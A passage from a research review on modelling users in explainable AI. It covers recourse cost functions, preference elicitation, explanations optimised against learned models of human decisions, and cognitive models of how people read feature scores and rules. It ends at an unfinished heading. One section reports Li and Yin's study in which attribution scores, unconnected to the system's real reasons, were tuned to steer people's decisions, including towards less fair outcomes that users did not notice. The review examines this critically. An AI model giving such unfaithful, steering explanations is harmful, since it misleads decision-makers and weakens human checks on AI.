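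Yadav and colleagues' sampling procedure randomly picks which features the imagined person is willing to change, then randomly divides a total preference of 1 among them. The cost of changing a feature is lower when its preference is higher, and it grows with the size of the change. The procedure measures size in steps (from high school to a master's degree is two), in percentiles, or in a mixture of the two.

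The tests used simulated users with real profiles from US census data and from COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida. Each user received ten options and counted as satisfied if at least one had a cost below 1 under a hidden cost function. In the census data, the better version of the method satisfied 76% of users, compared with 50% for the strongest existing method. In COMPAS, the figures were 84% and 66%.

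The simulated preferences can be strange. One simulated 24-year-old places 94% of his preference on changing his capital losses, so the lowest-cost advice for him is to go from having no capital loss to having one. The threshold for counting an option as satisfying is also lenient. For another simulated user, going from 32 to 70 hours of work a week has a cost of 0.695, which would count as satisfying even if it were the only option.

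The hidden cost functions came from the same distribution as the ones the method had sampled, so Yadav and colleagues also tested some mismatches. When the method measured changes in steps and the users measured them in percentiles, or the reverse, satisfaction stayed about the same. When users' willingness to change particular features was unlike anything in the sample, satisfaction fell by about 3 percentage points. In the journal version, *INSPIRE*, Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2024) again describe the method as robust to a misspecified cost distribution. But all these tests assume that the costs of separate changes add up, so they don't cover someone who could either study or work longer hours, but not both.

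### Whether a diverse list removes the need for a user model

Designers cannot reliably avoid modelling costs by offering options that are as different from each other as possible. In Yadav and colleagues' census experiment, a random search produced by far the most diverse lists and satisfied 6% of users. When they ran one simple search procedure with different objectives, it satisfied no users when it maximised diversity and 50% when it minimised expected cost. The simulated costs were of the kind that their own method optimises, so they were bound to favour it, but the result still shows that options can differ in many ways and all be high-cost.

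A diverse list therefore assumes a range of costs instead of a single set. This is an improvement, because a designer is more likely to be right that some applicants find debt easier to clear than about which ones do. But the range can still leave people out, as it did when the lender imagined only A and B.

Short lists also require a choice among the strategies within the range. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) describes a method that groups similar candidates and returns about three or four options. When it drew 16,000 candidates instead of 125, it found many more distinct strategies but showed applicants no more of them, so the share shown fell from 34% to 9% in the census data and from 22% to 1% in a German credit dataset. Huang and colleagues could show passengers an example of every main manoeuvre because the simulated car had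 only a few. A lender with hundreds of strategies has to decide which to leave out, and that requires an assumption about what applicants find hard.

### Asking applicants about their costs

Another objection to long lists, from De Toni and colleagues, is that people can properly compare only a few alternatives at a time. People also struggle to put numbers on their own costs. The group's method, PEAR, instead shows the applicant two to four plans, asks which she prefers, and updates a probability distribution over her costs. It then chooses the next set to be as informative as possible.

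PEAR allows for imprecise answers by assuming that the applicant picks a plan with probability proportional to e^(−λ × cost). Suppose it assigns a 90% chance to the assumed costs of 2 for income and 3 for debt, and a 10% chance to the real costs of 8 and 1. The expected costs are 2.6 for income and 2.8 for debt, so it would recommend income. When asked to choose, the applicant picks debt. With λ = 1, someone with the assumed costs would do so 27% of the time, and someone with the real costs almost always. Her answer therefore raises the probability of the real costs from 10% to 29%. The expected costs become 3.8 for income and 2.4 for debt, so PEAR would now recommend debt.

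With two plans, the lender could have just given her the one she picked. Questions are more useful when there are too many plans to show and an answer about one gives information about the rest. They cannot correct every mistake, though. No answer would have raised the probability of her real costs if PEAR had set it to zero at the start.

De Toni and colleagues simulated all their users. They drew the users' profiles from the census data and a credit dataset, and the users' costs from a mixture of six bell curves, the same kind of distribution PEAR starts with. Asking ten questions removed 55% to 91% of the extra cost of advice based on average preferences. The results were worst when users answered imprecisely and saw only two plans at a time.

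PEAR's advantage over methods that ask users nothing depends on the method. When answers were imprecise, PEAR's plans for the census users had an average cost of 147. The method that PEAR extends, which looks for short plans, averaged 286. Another method, which takes average costs into account, reached 154, only about 5% more than PEAR, but it found a working plan for 78% of users, while PEAR found one for practically everyone. The users left without a plan were probably harder cases, and the 154 average excludes them.

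De Toni and colleagues also tested a wrong assumption about how costs depend on each other. A manager, for example, may find it easier to get a raise than a junior employee does. Deleting all such links from PEAR's user model raised the average cost by about 18% for the census users, from 147 to 173, and by about 6% in the credit data. These increases are modest, but they come from one kind of error in a model that otherwise had the right form.

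*HARE* (Kancheti et al., 2025) adds user feedback to existing recourse methods. It reports better results than six of those methods achieve alone, again with simulated preferences.

### Changes that a person cannot make

Budde and colleagues criticise both PEAR and the method of sampling costs because either may offer someone a change they can't make. They distinguish hard constraints, which rule out changing a feature, from soft ones, which make it harder or easier to change. They propose asking applicants, before calculating anything, to mark the features they can't change, then rank the others or rate their difficulty. This takes less effort than a long exchange, but the designer still has to choose how to turn a rating of "hard" into a number.

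One experiment tested how hard constraints on which features can change affect the advice. It used simulated loan applicants with random preferences and four features (income, savings, loan size and loan length). An exhaustive search that accounted for how the features affected each other found realistic advice for 96% of applicants when all four features could change, 80% with three, 54% with two and 22% with one.

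Their faster method, a neural network, found changes that would reverse the decision for 99% of applicants, even with two features. But much of what it recommended was unrealistic. Only 48% of applicants would have ended up with a profile at least as typical of the data as their original one.

If a loan applicant has no realistic way to get approved, asking more questions about her preferences won't improve the advice. It may be most useful to tell her that nothing within her reach would change the decision, because she can then contest it or try another lender. A method that assumes she can change everything would recommend changes she can't make.

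### Counterfactuals in the reader's own vocabulary

A counterfactual can also fail because the reader doesn't notice part of the change. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, start from the words a reader uses for each feature. These words have fuzzy boundaries, so a value can be partly "medium" and partly "high". They count a change as perceptible if it alters the reader's description.

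The method replaces each number with a position on a scale from 0 to 1, built from words such as "low", "medium" and "high", and measures the cost of a change along that scale. Suppose a reader calls incomes up to 20,000 low, from 30,000 to 45,000 medium, and from 55,000 high. Every medium income is at 0.5, and 50,000, halfway between medium and high, is at 0.75. Going from 45,000 to 50,000 therefore has a cost of 0.25, and so does going from 32,000 to 50,000, although that raise is more than three times as large. The scale models the reader's perception, so a designer who wants to give advice would still need a model of effort.

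Bensalem and colleagues tested the method on predictions of flight delays in the United States. They compared it with DiCE, a standard method for producing several different counterfactuals, which uses the original numbers. All the changes in the new method's counterfactuals were perceptible, as its design guarantees. Only 31% of DiCE's counterfactuals contained only perceptible changes, or 49.5% when the researchers trained the predictor on the vocabulary scale as well. Almost all the others mixed perceptible and imperceptible changes, so a reader might think the visible changes were enough to prevent the delay. With the second predictor, however, the new method typically changed five features, while DiCE changed three.

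The two methods' sets of changed features overlapped by little more than a third on average, so modelling the vocabulary has a large effect on which explanation the reader gets, and a wrong vocabulary might too. The researchers used a common-sense vocabulary rather than one from an actual reader, and their work with users is still in progress.

### What people say about the advice

Yadav and colleagues specified the preferences of 100 simulated users, then had three undergraduate research assistants evaluate advice while playing those users. No applicants took part. The assistants preferred the method's advice in 57% of cases and the strongest competitor's in 25%, and had no preference in the rest. They judged 60% of the method's advice reasonable, and 33% of the competitor's. This suggests that people who know someone's preferences agree fairly well with the method's calculations, but it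 isn't evidence that real applicants have such preferences.

In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) recruited 362 workers in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had them imagine applying for one. Two weeks later, each participant received a rejection and five plans for reversing it, based on their own profile. The plans ranged from a single small change to more than ten changes. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out.

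The researchers compared these ratings with the two most common measures of cost, the number of changes and their total size. Neither measure was related to how reasonable people found a plan as an explanation. Some participants distrusted very small changes. One, whose plan was to telework for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, commented "Almost same" and gave the lowest rating. Another, whose plan included rising from ordinary employee to company president, gave the highest rating because the careers were so different.

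The sceptics had a point, because none of the plans named the real reason for the rejection. The imaginary lender rejected everyone because the loan was a third of their income, above its secret limit of a quarter. The researchers took the plans from the profiles of people with sufficiently high incomes, but left income out of the advice so that it wouldn't dominate every plan. The ratings might have followed the distance measures more closely if the explanations had been faithful.

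Willingness to act fell as plans grew, then levelled off. This partly supports the usual practice, since a method that recommends only the nearest change needs distance to predict willingness only among small changes. It is a problem for lists that include longer plans, because the measures give weight to differences among those plans even though people are about equally unwilling to carry out any of them. Ratings also varied between individuals in ways that distance didn't explain, and Tominaga and colleagues recommend adapting cost functions to the person. They measured stated intentions, so the study doesn't show which plans people would complete.

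The study also provides rare data on changes people really can't make. The researchers had already excluded changes such as losing a degree, yet participants said that 72 of the 1,810 plans included something they couldn't change. That is only 4%, but people evidently took "couldn't" strictly, because the plan that involved promotion to president was not one of the 72.

More recently, researchers have looked for better cost functions. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, found that nobody had seriously compared the existing ones, either computationally or from a human perspective. In their own comparison, the best functions used the Bradley-Terry model, which infers how hard each change is from many judgements about which of two changes is harder, but these functions came out ahead only when language models supplied additional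 judgements. A function fitted to pooled judgements may describe typical effort well and still be wrong about a particular person, such as the man with the medical bills.

Interactive tools could ask people how hard each change would be for them, but studies with people have so far mostly measured their impressions. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that people who spent longer with an interface that guided them through the process tended to find it more attractive, clear and dependable. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire for rating how usable advice is, and its ratings agreed with other participants' choices between pairs of explanations. Neither result shows whether asking people about difficulty leads to advice that is easier for them to follow. A direct test would base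 some loan applicants' advice on their own answers and others' on assumptions, then track who gets the loan and how much effort it takes.

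## Explanations optimised against a learned model of people's decisions

A cost function for recourse is based on a designer's idea of what people find hard. A designer who has records of what people decided after seeing explanations can instead train a neural network to predict their decisions, with no theory of how they reason. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained such networks and used them to work out which feature scores would lead people to a desired decision.

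### Adjusting the scores

In Li and Yin's experiments, a person sees a case, an AI system's recommendation and a feature attribution, then makes the final decision. The user model is a small two-layer network that predicts this decision from the same information. It also receives each feature's value multiplied by its attribution score, because a large score may draw attention to a feature. Li and Yin trained it on people's responses to LIME and SHAP scores, and to versions in which they had randomly removed or enlarged some scores.

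After training, the network stays fixed while a search adjusts the scores. The search looks for

the scores *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ that maximise P(desired decision | case, recommendation, scores),

provided that *e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ has the same sign as the recommendation.

P is the network's estimate, and the recommendation is coded as +1 or −1. The constraint prevents obvious contradictions, such as a refusal with scores that add up to an approval.

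Requiring the sum of the scores to match the decision doesn't make the scores faithful. The loan applicant's scores of +8 for income, −20 for debt and −14 for a missed payment add up to −26, which matches the refusal. Scores of −30 for income, +2 for debt and +2 for the missed payment also add up to −26, but under those scores her income is the reason for the refusal and her debt counts in her favour. Reversing all the signs in any set of scores that the constraint rules out gives a set that it allows.

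The constraint can even rule out the faithful scores. SHAP scores add up to the system's output for a case minus its average output. If the system gives someone a 40% chance of a high income and the average is 25%, the scores add up to +15 percentage points, even though the recommendation is "low income".

Nothing else in the method connects the scores to the system's reasons. The search starts from random numbers, and Li and Yin assume that whoever runs it cannot look inside the system.

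### Effects on decisions and ratings

Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. Each participant decided 15 cases, so each network learned from roughly 600 to 1,200 decisions.

| | Income | Reoffending | Biased text | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI system | 76% | 62% | 79% | 86% |
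| People who supplied training data | 78 | 80 | 72 | 42 |
| Accuracy of the network in predicting decisions | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| People's accuracy with adjusted scores, compared with LIME and SHAP | Higher | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The last row is for the benign goal of having people accept the AI's recommendation when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The explainer has no access to the right answer, so Li and Yin combined the recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone. They used this combination as the desired decision because it was generally more accurate than either the AI or people. When the desired decision differed from the recommendation, the scores had to support the recommendation overall but still lead people to reject it.

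In the toxicity task, people were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary scores, which left little room for improvement. That task also had the fewest people, with 42 for training and 46 seeing the benign scores, so a small gain would have been hard to detect.

No group saw the combined decision by itself, so the adjusted scores may have helped by hinting at a better answer than the one on the screen rather than by explaining anything. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation marks when its output is wrong, would improve decisions in the same way.

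Li and Yin also tested a harmful goal. The adjusted scores made people's decisions significantly less fair between groups in three of the four tasks, on one of two measures of fairness.

The networks were good enough for both purposes despite their many errors. An explainer has to identify which scores make a decision more likely, and a network can get that right even if it often mispredicts individuals. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, had some success using another rough user model to choose which of nine explanations of a price forecast to show in a stock-trading simulation. The model's predictions of people's trades correlated with the real ones at only 0.43, yet people followed the AI's preferred trades more closely than earlier groups had with simpler selection rules. They also seemed to earn more when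 the forecasts were accurate. But the explanations were chosen to make people agree with the AI, so when the forecasts were poor, a better user model might only have led people into bad trades more reliably.

Participants in Li and Yin's study rated the adjusted scores about as transparent and useful as LIME and SHAP, whether the scores were adjusted for a benign or a harmful goal. Their ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Each person saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with, but most users of real systems are in the same position. A company that monitored only such ratings would not notice if somebody replaced its explanations. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites other research in which people's opinions of AI advisers and their reliance on the advice diverged.

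### Selecting the words a reader would consider relevant

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changed which of the AI's reasons people noticed without inventing new ones. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI, and LIME highlighted the ten words in each review that most influenced the AI. The user model was a simple classifier that predicted which words a reader would consider relevant, based on judgements about ten other reviews, and the display greyed out the other highlighted words.

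In the first study, 118 participants each supplied the judgements for their own user model. Those who picked out words unprompted gave only 11 different words on average, mostly positive, and the resulting models often greyed out useful words such as "best". Those who instead agreed or disagreed with LIME's highlights approved about 52 words. Neither approach significantly changed accuracy, although both groups tended to feel they understood the AI better.

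The second study used one user model for everyone, based on the majority view of earlier participants. On randomly drawn reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and people accepted 31.5% of the AI's wrong predictions instead of 44.4%. The 20 fixed reviews from the first study again produced no significant gain. Lai and colleagues never tried the personal models on random reviews, so the results don't show that a shared model is better.

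Half of the AI's predictions in these tests were wrong by design. The published averages imply that people accepted about 95% of its correct predictions, up from 94%. The greying therefore did not make them doubt the AI indiscriminately, unlike the heat maps in Yang and colleagues' first study, which largely did. If the same rates held at the AI's usual accuracy of 85%, people's accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

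The improvement probably came from greying out words such as "this" and "to", which sometimes contributed to the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer rose from 36% to 44%. The grey words stayed visible, so readers could still see that the AI had used them. Hiding them would tidy the display but remove evidence that a developer needs to find the fault. Even greying could make the AI's reasons look more sensible than they are. Participants' feeling of understanding doesn't show whether it did, because none of them had to predict the AI's output.

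### Comments and hints from language models

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a behaviour model to choose which comments written by GPT-4 to show people. Each comment suggested how one feature of a case might have contributed to the AI's recommendation, though GPT-4 had no information about how the AI worked. Showing people all the comments, or a random series of them, did not significantly improve their decisions about income or reoffending. The behaviour model estimates how each comment changes a person's inclination. It picks the comments most likely to lead them to the desired decision and stops when no further comment should help. The desired decision is again a combination of human and AI judgement.

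People who received these selections decided more accurately than people who saw comments at random or in order of LIME's scores. The advantage remained when the three groups saw about the same number of comments, so it was not just due to brevity. But for reoffending, Li and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy over showing the recommendation alone. The selections were also one-sided. About two thirds of the comments supported the recommendation when it matched the desired decision, compared with only 11% to 15% when it did not match.

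Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations for people trying to tell human-written social media posts from AI-written ones. The explanations were hints about what to look for. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a network to predict them from the post and the hint. They then rewarded the language model for hints that, according to this network, would lead people to the right answer.

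The researchers also repeated the training with decisions from a language model standing in for the participants. In a test on new posts with 693 people, estimated accuracy was 63.7% with hints fitted to human decisions and 55.1% with hints fitted to the language model's decisions. This is a rare direct measurement of how much a wrong user model lowers real people's accuracy. The loss is at least 8.6 percentage points, since even better hints may exist. The result calls for caution because the four groups in the test ranged from 119 to 230 people. Random assignment alone would rarely produce such uneven groups, so people may have dropped out at different rates.

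Shu and colleagues also estimated how accurate such a user model can be. People respond differently to the same post and hint, so always predicting the majority response would have matched only 72.9% of the decisions. Their network matched 71.0% on new posts, which makes Li and Yin's 65% to 79% seem reasonably good. But the comparison is unreliable because there were only about four decisions for each hint. If people had decided by coin toss, the majority response in each group of four would still have matched 69% of the decisions. The true limit is therefore probably lower than 72.9%, and the network's 71.0% is surprisingly close to it or even above it.

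### Whether better decisions are enough

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions. By that measure, Li and Yin's benign scores were good explanations in three tasks. Li and colleagues defend GPT-4's comments on similar grounds. They argue that the comments prompt people to think about the case, and that methods that try to report an AI's real reasons often disagree with each other. If the aim is a better decision, the reasons behind the recommendation may not matter. They concede that such comments can give people a false picture of the AI or cover up its biases.

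*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates whether an explanation is faithful to the model from whether the model is right about the world. A set of scores can therefore lead someone to the correct answer and still be unfaithful. Shanklin and colleagues found that measures of faithfulness disagree with each other, but this does little to defend Li and Yin's scores, because the search that produces them never checks how the system behaves when features change.

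Another, practical objection is that an explainer able to estimate the right decision well enough to steer people towards it could just show them the estimate. When Shu and colleagues trained the same language model to give its own verdict, it judged 85.7% of posts correctly, far more than people did with the best hints. They withheld the verdict so that participants would examine the text themselves. But the hints can imply it, since "informal" language suggests a human author and "neatly balanced" phrases suggest an AI. Someone who follows such a hint may be receiving the model's verdict in a less reliable form.

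Steering people toward a decision also weakens the independent check that a human decision-maker is supposed to provide. If that decision is wrong, a more effective explanation does more harm.

Usefulness can still guide the choice among explanations that are true of the system. Chakraborti and colleagues did this for plans by allowing only corrections that agreed with the planner's own model. In feature attribution, it would mean choosing which accurate scores to emphasise, as Lai and colleagues did, instead of searching through all possible scores.

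*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) makes similarly limited use of a prediction of people's decisions. Its system, which advises on exercise, predicts what an average person would choose and explains only how the AI's choice differs from that. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' own skill at the task more than ordinary justifications did, without making their assisted decisions less accurate. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative taught people less, but the difference was only marginally significant. Measuring what people can do unaided is a stricter test of an explanation's usefulness, because hints about the current answer aren't enough to improve the result.

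*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing faithfulness by counterfactual simulation, which compares an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. The loan applicant who saw −30 for income would expect a pay rise to reverse the refusal, but the lender's system would still refuse her.

### New people and new tasks

The gains reported by Li and colleagues and by Shu and colleagues held for new participants and new cases, but the participants came from the same kinds of population as the training data, and the tasks stayed the same. Fukuchi and Yamada tested new people on the same 60 trading days used to train their user model. The model had a separate code for each day, so it could not have handled a new day without retraining.

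The best explanation could differ between groups of users. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when participants saw only the AI's label, crowd workers accepted about 76% of its wrong suggestions about tutoring, while tutors accepted about 66%. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI also gave written reasoning. A user model fitted to crowd workers could therefore mispredict how much the reasoning would help or harm tutors.

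People's experience with other AI systems also matters. The 240 participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) carried their expectations of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next, even when the tasks were unrelated. Li and Yin's networks cannot represent this, because their only inputs are the current case, recommendation and scores.

The desired decision can also be wrong in a new setting, and explanations would then steer people towards the wrong answer even if the user model were perfect. Combining human and AI judgements well requires knowing how the two are related, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that this relation can shift between topics in ways that are hard to anticipate.

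Some researchers are trying to build models of people that carry over between tasks. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses traits such as risk aversion and trust to predict people's choices in economic games with different rules. The fit varies substantially between individuals. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a language model to predict a person's behaviour in one psychology experiment from their behaviour in another.

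Li and colleagues recommend continually collecting new data, since people's responses to AI may change. If an explainer shows only the explanations its user model selects, the new data would contain little information about how people respond to the others. The explainer would have to keep showing some explanations at random, as Li and Yin did with their altered scores, and some users would get worse explanations as a result.

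## Cognitive models of how people read feature scores and rules

Li and Yin's networks predict what people will decide but not how they reach the decision. When such a network is wrong about someone, its designer can't tell whether that person misread the scores, forgot an earlier case or ignored the display. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, built a user model meant to distinguish these causes. They listened to people reading feature scores, wrote a small program for each way of reading them, and looked for the program that best matched each of several hundred new people. Like Yang and colleagues' similarity theory for heat maps, CoAX models reasoning as well as decisions, and it includes bad reasoning.

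### From interviews to strategies

Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting an AI system's output for cases with five features, such as the alcohol and acidity of a red wine. They disguised the outputs as "Type 1" and "Type 2". Each student worked with two of three displays. One showed only the feature values. Another added importance scores, which include only the contributions that support the output and don't show which output it is. The third added signed scores, with bars pointing towards one type or the other. After every prediction, the students saw the AI's answer.

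Two of the researchers labelled what the students had said, grouped related labels and merged similar ones, and the third reviewed the result. Four strategies remained:

- Attribution sum: add up the scores for each type. Everyone who saw signed scores did this, often using only the longest bars. Some students with importance scores did it too, after working out a direction for each feature from earlier cases.
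- Salient features: find the features with the highest importance in this case, and recall earlier cases with similar values for them.
- Sensitive features: ignore the scores, and compare cases on a few features that seem to matter every time.
- Importance patterns: treat the scores themselves as the thing to match, for example by answering "Type 1" whenever vinegar taint scores higher than alcohol. This is a mistake, because a feature's importance also depends on its value.

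### One wine, two answers

Most of these strategies depend on remembering earlier cases. In CoAX, each remembered case *x*′ pulls the reader towards its own label with a weight of

S(*x*, *x*′) = e^(−α*d*(*x*, *x*′) + A), where A = −λ ln(time since *x*′).

Here *d* is the distance between the two cases on the features the reader attends to, and α is how sharply the reader distinguishes between cases. The forgetting rate λ is 0.5 for everyone, which amounts to dividing the weight by the square root of the elapsed time. If A falls below a personal threshold ρ, the reader can't recall the case at all. The probability of answering "Type 2" is then

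total weight of the remembered Type 2 cases / total weight of all remembered cases.

Suppose a wine has these scores towards Type 2: alcohol +1.0, vinegar taint −0.9, sulphates −0.7, pH −0.2 and sulphur dioxide +0.1. They add up to −0.7, and the AI's output is Type 1. A reader who uses attribution sum answers "Type 2" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−ζ × sum)), where ζ is how strongly the reader responds to the total. At ζ = 3 that probability is 11%, so this reader will probably be right about the AI's output.

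Another reader ignores the scores and goes by alcohol, the feature that has best separated the two types so far. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new wine's alcohol is 0.8. With α = 10, the reader's memories have these weights:

| Remembered wine | Alcohol | Time since | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 | 0.9 | 100 | e^(−1) / 10 = 0.037 |
| Type 2 | 0.6 | 64 | e^(−2) / 8 = 0.017 |
| Type 1 | 0.5 | 25 | e^(−3) / 5 = 0.010 |

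This reader answers "Type 2" with probability 0.054 / 0.064, or 84%. If ρ = −2.2, the reader can't recall the oldest wine and the probability drops to 63%, so the wrong answer is still more likely. More accurate scores would not help, because this reader doesn't use them.

Knowing a person's strategy isn't always enough to predict their answer, so CoAX also estimates how many features they take in. Someone who adds up signed scores but looks only at the longest bar sees just the +1.0 for alcohol and answers "Type 2" with 95% probability.

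### Matching the programs to 335 people

For the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited 335 people through the crowdworking site Prolific, and turned away another 165 who failed questions about the display. Participants predicted an AI's outputs about wine, forest cover or income, and each saw one kind of display. In each of two sessions, they practised on 10 cases, then predicted 18 outputs with the scores visible and 18 without them. The table shows participants' accuracy, with the accuracy of CoAX's simulated users in brackets.

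| Percentage of outputs predicted correctly | Income | Forest cover | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, visible | 86 (79) | 95 (96) | 84 (81) |
| Importance scores, visible | 80 (77) | 62 (65) | 65 (66) |
| Signed scores, removed for the test | 80 (73) | 57 (56) | 67 (68) |
| Importance scores, removed for the test | 74 (69) | 59 (58) | 69 (69) |
| No scores at any time | 68 (61) | 58 (56) | 61 (65) |

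The top row is weak evidence of understanding, because people can more or less read the output off the sum of the bars. To avoid this problem, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on different cases from the ones they had explained. The rows with the scores removed come closer to that kind of test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that practice with scores had a lasting benefit, but in their own significance tests the trained groups differed from the untrained ones in only one of six comparisons, importance scores for wine.

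To find each person's strategy, the researchers searched for the parameter values that made that person's answers most probable under each program, then kept the program with the best score after a penalty for complexity. When signed scores were visible, attribution sum was the only reading strategy they found. With importance scores, 37% to 39% of people seemed to add up the scores, depending on the task, and 22% to 35% ignored them. Random answering best matched 14.2% of participants. The researchers left them out when comparing strategies but included them when measuring how well CoAX fitted.

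They then created simulated users with the same mix of strategies and parameters. The accuracy of the simulated groups correlated with that of the human groups at 0.988. The parameters came from the same people whose accuracy the simulation reproduced, which makes the high correlation less impressive. The correlation also doesn't reflect differences in overall accuracy. On the income task, the simulated users were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than people with every display.

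### What counts as a good fit

A model can match group averages and still be wrong about individuals. A stricter measure is the negative log-likelihood, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each of a person's actual answers. Lower is better, and a model that always gives both answers 50% scores 0.69. Three machine-learning stand-ins for users served as baselines. This approach goes back to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which trains an algorithm to do the user's task.

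| Negative log-likelihood | No scores | Importance scores | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| CoAX | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

With signed scores, CoAX typically gave a person's answer a probability of about 73%, and the neural network about 65%. But the comparison favored CoAX, because the researchers could choose its strategy and tune up to three parameters using the same answers they then scored it on. The stand-ins learned the AI's outputs from the 10 practice cases, and the researchers tuned only a few settings, such as network size, to each person. The comparison included no networks like Li and Yin's, which learned from people's decisions and would have been a harder test for CoAX.

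The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, corrects for some of this flexibility. It equals

2 × total negative log-likelihood + number of fitted parameters × ln(number of answers),

and again lower is better. The second term penalises parameters because each one helps a model fit accidents in the data. With 18 answers, an extra parameter costs 2.9 points. CoAX has slightly better BICs than the stand-ins with no scores or importance scores. With signed scores, its BIC is 25.7 and the neural network's is 21.3, so the network wins, although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best fit.

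The average BIC of 25.7 may be a mistake. Three parameters and a log-likelihood of 0.31 should give about 19.8. The researchers also included random answering as an option and kept the lowest BIC for each person, so the average shouldn't be above 25.0, the score for pure guessing with no parameters. Unless somebody recalculates the figures, readers can't use them to decide which model is better for signed scores.

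### Trading accuracy against time

CoAX assigns each person a single strategy per block of answers. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents a second model, CoXAM, in which simulated users can switch strategies. The explanations in this paper describe the whole AI system instead of one output. "Weights" are a list of numbers to multiply the feature values by, and "rules" are a decision tree.

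Interviews with 24 students revealed three strategies for forward simulation. Some students who saw weights roughly multiplied and added in their heads. Others judged intuitively from each weight's direction and how high the feature's value looked on its bar. Those who saw the tree followed its branches.

A simulated user chooses the strategy with the highest value, where

value = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time,

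and γ is what a second is worth to that user. The model allows one second for each item the user reads and two for each calculation. It adds thinking time, which is longest when the evidence is nearly balanced. For weights, the strength of the evidence is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of the individual contributions. If the invented wine's scores were contributions of this kind, the strength would be 0.7 / 2.9, or 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the user would be slow and error-prone.

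In CoXAM's simulations of the wine task with the explanation visible, following the tree gave 72.1% accuracy in 8.7 seconds, and using the weights by feel gave 75.5% in 11.2 seconds. The weights added 3.4 percentage points of accuracy but took 2.5 seconds longer, so a user who knew these figures should prefer the tree if a second is worth more to them than about 1.4 points. Real users can't know the figures in advance, so CoXAM trains a small neural network by reinforcement learning on other datasets to pick the strategy.

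Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people shown both formats favoured the tree because it was quicker. This explanation of people's answers comes from the CoXAM model, which the researchers didn't fit to response times. They took its reading and calculation times from earlier psychology research, so the model's timing assumptions remain largely untested.

### When weights or rules worked better

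The CoXAM study had 340 participants, after 300 others had failed the comprehension questions. They made 40 forward predictions and 40 counterfactual changes each, about wine or mushrooms. The paper counts 27,600 trials, though 340 people with 80 each would make 27,200. Participants saw weights, rules, or a random mixture of the two, and the explanation was visible in only some of the trials. These were the clearest differences:

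| Accuracy | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, forward simulation, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, forward simulation, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, counterfactual simulation | 43.6% | 26.8% |

People who had learned from the tree scored 11 percentage points lower on wine and 15 lower on mushrooms when they could no longer see it. Those who had learned from weights did about as well without seeing them. The researchers suggest that the tree suited mushrooms because the features' effects are less linear there, but the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

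So the better format depended on the data and on whether readers could still see the explanation. A designer could act on both facts without modelling anyone's reasoning. CoXAM adds a possible reason for the differences. In its simulations with the wine data, doing the arithmetic with the weights visible was no better than guessing (48.6%), compared with 75.5% for going by feel. Bin Rawshan and colleagues therefore suggest teaching people to go by feel.

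The researchers' own tutorial included a "possible shortcut", which was to focus on the features that usually contribute most and check whether their bars were very high or low. The interviewees went through this tutorial too, so going by feel may be partly a strategy the researchers suggested, and people without the hint might read weights differently.

CoXAM reproduced the human groups' forward-simulation accuracy with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. The evidence for individuals is less clear. With 40 answers, pure guessing has a BIC of 55.5 (lower is better). CoXAM's ranged from 48.8 to 54.1, so it was always better than guessing, but sometimes only slightly. Almost all the rivals it beat were no better than guessing. The only rival that was clearly better than guessing assumes that people answer as the mushroom tree would, apart from occasional random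 errors. It also beat CoXAM, with a BIC of 47.1 against 52.5.

### Asking people to change the output

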